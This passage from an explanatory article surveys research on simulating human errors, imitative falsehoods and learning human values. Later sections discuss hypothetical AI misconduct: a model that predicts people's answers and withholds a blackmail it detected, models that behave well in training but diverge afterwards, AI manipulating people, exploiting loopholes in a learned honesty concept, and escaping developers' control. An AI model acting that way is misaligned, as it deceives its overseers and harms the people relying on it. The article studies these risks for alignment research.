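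More capable models generally slipped less often, the opposite of the result in the reading test. This may be because a detailed profile gives a stronger model something definite to follow, whereas with "a typical fifth-grader" it has to work out which questions such a child would miss. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it slightly increased the slips when the model had the earlier conversation.

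### Training on mistakes

Do and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on conversations in which simulated students changed their minds only after relevant feedback. Qwen3-4B's selective flip score on arithmetic rose by 0.555. GPT-4o mini wrote the conversations from instructions on how the student should respond, so the models learned this behaviour without records of real pupils.

*Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) presents MISTAKE, a training method that works without examples of human errors. A model invents a wrong answer to a maths question, infers a misconception that would explain it, and then answers the question as a student with that misconception. For example, a student who thinks the range of a list is its largest number would give 17 as the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The method gives more weight in training to examples in which the simulated student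 reaches the invented answer, and discards those in which the student reaches the correct one.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and tested it on questions with wrong options that educators had written and linked to misconceptions. Given the misconception, the model chose the matching option 44.4% of the time, up from 40.8%. The reported 9% improvement is relative, and the absolute gain is only 3.6 percentage points. The check helped more when the model had to write wrong answers itself, raising the share that matched the educators' options from 22.6% to 37.1%.

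*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained simulators on real records. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on many learners' answers in one subject, then made a separate version for each of 60 learners using that person's records. A chess player had 1,000 records, and a learner of English only 73. The table shows how well the simulators matched unseen answers, measured by the share of moves predicted in chess, the similarity of error rates and types in English essays, and the share of chosen options predicted in maths.

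| Subject | Comparison model | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.45 (Maia-2) | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| English writing | 0.51 (untrained Qwen) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Maths | 0.49 (untrained Qwen) | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The simulators' gain over GPT-5.4 is large in chess and small in maths, where there were only 15 students. The simulators also responded to a tutor's guidance more often than GPT-5.4 did. But Yang and colleagues counted every change to the correct answer as a success and did not test irrelevant guidance, so a simulator that corrected itself after any feedback would get full marks on their measure, though it would get zero on the selective flip score.

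*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to act as students with a misconception became worse at solving problems correctly unless the training data also included correct solutions. The models learned the misconceptions only when the training examples included the faulty steps. Final answers alone were not enough, however many examples there were.

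### Missing knowledge or post-training

A prompted model might fail to make human mistakes because it does not know which mistakes people make, or because post-training has inclined it too strongly toward the right answer. The best evidence on post-training comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments. Pretrained models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison.

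The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But they grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the pretrained models got better at predicting people. Post-training does not have to make a model less humanlike, since extra training on human choices improved Centaur's predictions even on new tasks.

Post-training also seems to make it harder for models to act on what they know. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared models' repeated answers with a target distribution. Total variation, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, was 0.15 to 0.34 higher in instruction-tuned models than in their pretrained versions, and in OLMo-2 it rose at every stage of post-training. A model with this problem could know that a third of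 pupils get a question wrong and still answer it correctly every time. The pretrained models were not reliable either.

Models probably also lack some of the knowledge needed to make human mistakes. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions in Ross and Andreas's test but chose the wrong answer that fitted a stated misconception only 66.3% of the time. Some of these failures could be due to a strong pull towards correct answers, but they could also occur because the model doesn't know which answer the misconception leads to. No amount of general training text can show how a particular chess player tends to go wrong, which may be why individual records helped StudentSim.

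Researchers could separate the two explanations by following one open model, such as Olmo 3, through its training. At each stage, they would ask the model what share of pupils choose each wrong answer to a set of unpublished questions. They would also have it continue answer sheets that begin with real pupils' answers, a format that suits pretrained models, which follow instructions poorly. If the pretrained model continued the sheets realistically, and later versions could still estimate the shares but filled in correct answers, post-training would be the obstacle. If every version failed at both tasks until it was trained on pupils' records, the obstacle would be missing knowledge.

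### Stand-ins for human participants

Some researchers and companies want to use language models in place of people in experiments and market research, mainly because models are fast and cheap. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites studies in which models reproduced experimental findings, approximated the opinions of social groups and predicted the effects of treatments. Nearly all these studies used post-trained models, and pretrained ones might do better.

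A simulated person can also be useful without being very accurate. Yang and colleagues used StudentSim to train a chess tutor, and 90.5% of its explanations were free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the StudentSim tutor's training also rewarded accurate descriptions of the board, which may account for much of the gain. Chess players judged the explanations, so the study did not establish whether anyone learned more from them.

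Lin argues against replacing human participants with models, partly because developers build models to outperform the average person, so there is no reason to assume that models represent the average person. Models are particularly weak at reproducing variation between people. *SimBench* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models better at simulating answers to questions on which people mostly agree, but worse on questions that divide them. Binz and colleagues found that telling a model details about a participant, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's responses.

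A study can also reach a different conclusion with simulated participants than with real ones. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two methods by which a writing assistant can learn a user's style from edits to its summaries. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods quickly beat an assistant that learned nothing. With 30 people, only one method led to any improvement, and that improvement was doubtful because the method's users seemed tired and had mostly deleted sentences. The summaries people edited for children averaged 88 tokens, while GPT-4o's averaged 157.

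This was a small study of an old model, and the researchers excluded more than half of the people who finished it, mostly for rushing or for leaving the first summary unchanged. Real participants do behave this way, but a designer would not discover that by testing a study on a model that diligently edits every summary. Lin recommends using models to supplement human data and confirming the models' results with people. That reduces the savings, but researchers could still use simulations to decide which experiments are worth running.

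## Consequences for truthful answers and for values in new situations

A model can be better off without some human quirks but not others. A random access code should not affect how anyone rates a scientific paper, so a model that ignores the code gives better ratings. But people's sense of what counts as a lie or a broken promise also comes partly from how they think, and a different kind of learner might never arrive at it by studying the world. A model without that sense could make judgements that people would reject.

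### Imitative falsehoods

Language models can repeat popular misconceptions simply because they are good at predicting text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the model's training text. Arithmetic mistakes can have a different cause. GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. As models learn better, they should make fewer mistakes of this kind but produce more imitative falsehoods.

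To test this, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of them. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of the questions. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass reflecting light.

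A larger model can store more of what people write, including their superstitions, so the description-length condition predicts this decline. The design of the test could also have contributed. While writing the questions, the researchers dropped those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, and they counted "No comment" as truthful, which favours models that say little. But larger models also did worse in another family, GPT-Neo/J, which had not been used to choose the questions, and on a multiple-choice version, where models could not avoid answering. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Imitation is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the decline.

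Lin and colleagues expected training on something other than web text to help more than increasing model size alone, and post-training on human ratings and checked answers has since become standard. TruthfulQA is no longer a good measure of progress, because *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence that its questions have leaked into training data. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) instead tested models and people on 28 statements about autism. Models got 44.8% of them wrong and people 36.2%, while GPT-4, the best of the models, got 41.6% wrong. About a fifth of the people had a close relationship with an autistic person, which may have corrected some myths that are common in text. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result shows only that the post-training of its time left many misconceptions in place.

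The distribution of people's errors also affects which ones a model repeats. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the incorrect solutions that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

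When the errors in the training data were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was 48.8%, and it stayed close to 50% in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The difference was larger when the 86-million-parameter models had to write out their most probable solution. Those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule. Random errors split their probability among many wrong solutions, as scattered blunders do in chess, while a shared misconception puts all of it on one. When the false rule was four times as common as the correct one, models preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

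Krestnikov expected models to resist complicated false rules more than simple ones, but they did not. When the number of constants in the false rule rose from 1 to 64, the correct solution's share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. This weakens the description-length account less than it may seem to, because a model that has not worked out a complicated false rule can still learn that half of all solutions are wrong. It then predicts best by giving half its probability to wrong solutions of some kind.

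### Honest answers and predicted human answers

Training answers can also contain errors other than well-known misconceptions. In 2021 Christiano considered a model that watches video and is trained on people's answers to questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. The model could learn to answer from its own understanding of events, or it could learn to predict what those people would answer. The two methods give the same answers whenever the people are right. If someone is blackmailing Alice and the people have not noticed, an honest model would reveal the blackmail, while a model that predicts people's answers would leave it out even if it had detected it.

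Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce a predictor. First, a predictor may be simpler than an honest model. A model that represents events already represents the people involved, so a predictor only has to look up what they would say, whereas an honest model needs rules for putting its whole representation of the world into words. For illustration, Christiano put the lookup at 1,000 bits and the rules at 10,000. Second, a predictor also fits the answers that people get wrong.

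The second reason would eventually outweigh any inductive bias towards honesty. As with any quirk, predicting the errors becomes worthwhile once it saves more bits than it adds to the model. Suppose the honest method is simpler by 9,000 bits but needs 3 extra bits for each predictable error. With one error in 1,000 answers, the predictor overtakes it after 3 million answers. With one in a million, this takes 3 billion. If there are no errors, the honest method keeps its advantage, unless the inductive bias favoured the predictor to begin with, as Christiano feared.

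Human errors favour predicting people's answers over answering honestly only if the model can anticipate the errors. In another of Christiano's examples, people miscount the chairs in a room because one is hidden from view. If the model has not noticed the hidden chair either, it will give the same wrong count whether it answers honestly or predicts what people would say. People's answers therefore only have to be free of errors that the model could recognise, but this gets harder as models become more capable. Christiano suggested adding cases in which a more careful process had corrected people's first answers, so that a model predicting the first answers would fail. But the model might then learn to predict the careful process instead. In the weak-to-strong experiments, student models tended to learn the task before they learned their supervisor's errors, so stopping training early may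 also help.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, a model answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check what it says about temperature and rainfall, but no instrument records sunshine. A model that reports its best guess and a model that gives whatever answer the developers would judge correct could behave identically throughout training, then disagree about sunshine.

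The theorem rules out certainty, but it does not show that dishonest models are likely, because an inductive bias towards honesty could still make honest models the usual result. The theorem also does not apply to methods that examine a model's internal activity. These methods may be promising because a model that reproduces a human error can still represent the truth internally. Maia-2, for example, internally represented threats that its moves did not address.

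*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get better answers by varying the quality of supervision. The model learns during training what evaluators of different quality would want, and after training it has to give the answers an ideal evaluator would want. No ideal evaluator supplied any training data, so success depends on whether the model correctly extrapolates the trend from poor to good evaluators.

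### Generalising as a person would

In imitative generalisation, people decide how to extend what a model has learned to new cases. Christiano had proposed having people label a sample of the new cases, but they may lack the knowledge to do so. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes explains how the model could first supply that knowledge in a form people can use.

In Barnes's example, people who do not know dog breeds have to label photographs of dogs. They have one set with correct labels, in which every husky is standing on snow, and an unlabelled set, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first set might learn that any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half shows a husky. That rule fits the labelled photographs as well as "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", but most people would find it a much less plausible definition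 of a breed.

The method searches for written instructions *z* with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person following them would give photograph *x* its correct label *y*. The search would need more judgements than people could make, so models learn to imitate both kinds. The two descriptions of a husky fit the labels equally well, so the choice between them depends on P(z). If people find the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels, it scores about 10 bits higher. People then use the chosen instructions to label some photographs from the second set, and a network trained on those labels labels the rest. The network only has to imitate people on the kinds of photograph it was trained on.

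Barnes presents this as a research proposal with serious open problems. Searching through long texts is difficult, and some of what a network learns about images or protein folding may be impractical to put into words. One alternative is to give people a neural network with notes on what its parts do. If the notes labelled one part a "snow detector" and people saw that it alone could set off the "husky detector", they could reject that explanation as implausible.

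The method deliberately gives a model human biases, possibly including mistaken ones such as the clinical lore about suspicious patients and peculiar eyes. In principle, enough contrary records would outweigh a low P(z) for the correct rule. But people also judge how well each rule fits the records, and the same bias could distort that judgement.

### Inferring values from biased choices

A system could infer people's goals from their behaviour and help people achieve them, instead of copying what people do. This kind of inference is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. It is difficult because people's choices reflect both their goals and their mistakes, and the choices alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

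Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour π as the result of a planner p applied to a goal R:

p(R) = π

The planner includes all the person's biases. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does whatever p would do if the goal were reversed. Applying it to the reversed goal gives

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

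A shopkeeper who orders whatever will earn the most could want profit and be good at pursuing it, or could want to lose money and always choose the worst way to do so. Observing more orders cannot show which is true, because both explanations predict the same orders.

A simplicity prior doesn't help either, since reversing the planner and the goal adds only a few bits. Some absurd descriptions may even be simpler than the sensible one. An example is the description of a person as perfectly rational and wanting only to do what they do. Anchoring is not an error under that description, because someone who answers 45 after seeing a 65 wanted to answer 45.

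A sensible description of a person's behaviour has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. To infer what the goods were worth to them, a system would have to know how much the digits had changed each price, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The researchers proved that absurd descriptions are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable choice of programming language. They only conjecture that every sensible description is more complicated, and support this mainly with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. They conclude that a system needs some assumptions about human goals or rationality that it cannot learn from behaviour alone.

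Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a few weak assumptions would be enough to learn human biases in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work, but a system that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

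The researchers simulated people moving around a grid that contained rewarding and harmful squares. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned and used this to infer which squares they valued. The researchers always assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and either that the person was close to rational or that their goals were already known for some tasks.

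The table shows how much of the maximum reward someone would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, averaged over all the simulated people.

| Method | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume rationality with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from near-rationality | 85.0% to 86.4% |
| Learn the biases, with neither assumption | −3.9% to 2.6% |

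Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with an extra assumption about goals or rationality, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies. Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because the learned planners were neural networks and planned imprecisely. For a perfectly rational simulated person, an exact planner recovered goals worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. But the exact planner averaged only 71.9% across all the simulated people, so it must have done much worse on some of the others. None of these tests involved real people.

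Models have since become much better at predicting human choices, as Centaur and the chess models show. Better prediction alone does not solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume perfect knowledge of what people do in their argument. Training on text may help more. People often write about which of their choices they regret and which they stand by, and a language model could learn from this the assumptions that people use to tell mistakes from preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when others are being irrational. But a model that has learned these judgements may not use them when it acts.

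### Extending human concepts

Values also have to apply to situations nobody has met before. In 2026 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argued that philosophy is partly a way of deciding how familiar concepts extend to unfamiliar cases. Someone with settled views on how to treat people and pets may not know whether using pigs in medical experiments is right. There may be no objectively correct way to extend those views, but people may still care that the answer comes from their own way of reflecting. Carlsmith calls this human-like philosophy and thinks at least some of it depends on contingent features of human psychology.

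Suppose a model learns about honesty from records in which every lie is a false statement. The rule "Do not say anything false" is short and fits those records. Most people would also object to a salesperson who misleads a customer using only true statements, but the records would not lead a learner with a simplicity prior to add that complication. Krueger's planner without human limits would arise in the same way, because the training data never made it necessary to learn those limits.

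Carlsmith worries most about manipulation. Advanced AI systems will probably have many ways of influencing people, including some that people do not understand, and will need to recognise which ones people would object to if they understood them. A very capable system could probably predict how people would apply the concept of manipulation to these new methods, so the harder task is making it act on that prediction. The training is difficult to check because experiments can't settle whether an ethical judgement is right. Carlsmith also thinks that many philosophical mistakes would do little lasting harm, and that an AI system does not need subtle philosophy to recognise that it should not kill everyone or escape from its developers' control.

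A more optimistic view is that capable systems will reach sound answers anyway. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution selected people for reproduction, not philosophical insight, yet general intelligence let them discover some philosophical truths. The same might happen with AI. A superintelligent system would presumably also lack the usual human biases, such as underweighting large problems because their scale is hard to picture. Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

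To improve the odds, Bentham's Bulldog favours a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several systems that reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that system about ethics. But Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the best way of reasoning about physics may not be the best for ethics, and that careful reasoning may only make a system's beliefs consistent with a bad starting point.

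The disagreement depends partly on whether moral questions have answers independent of human psychology. If they do, a system without human biases has an advantage. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if the answers instead depend on what people would value after reflection, an AI could find this out. But Carlsmith is mainly concerned with whether the system would act on the answer, rather than whether it would know it. A system would also have to decide which biases to discard. On reflection, many people would agree that they care too little about large disasters, but far fewer would agree that they care too much about their own children. A simple rule that counts everyone equally treats both as the same kind of error.

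### Safety without fully human motives

An AI system's motives may not have to be fully human for it to be safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI with strange drives, and that the AI would pursue those drives with catastrophic results. In an earlier essay responding to them, Carlsmith accepts that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible could create a world with almost nothing that people value. But developers could instead aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and Carlsmith thinks such systems could have more errors in their motives and still be safe.

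Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI may still behave honestly in every new situation that matters. Similarly, two people might disagree about what counts as honest in bizarre hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy in practice.

Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. An image classifier may make mistakes that no person would and still label most new photographs correctly. The item-by-item comparisons of people and classifiers support this, since some classifiers were more accurate than people despite having very different error patterns. But older classifiers also did well on ordinary photographs, and they made mistakes when shape and texture conflicted. An AI's concept of honesty could likewise work well in ordinary cases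 and fail when only one of two features that usually occur together is present.

Small differences matter more when a system searches for ways around a rule. Suppose schmonesty permits one dishonest plan in every 10,000. A system that picked a plan at random would rarely pick a dishonest one, but a system that examined 100,000 plans for making money would find about ten that were dishonest but permitted, and it might well choose one if it would make more money. Carlsmith recognises this problem and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the motives of strange AI systems that are smarter than people.

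In the 2026 essay, Carlsmith suggests using AI first for work that does not depend on subtle human judgement, including research on making later systems more human-like. This may not postpone the risk of manipulation, because the systems that help with the research could already be capable of manipulating people.
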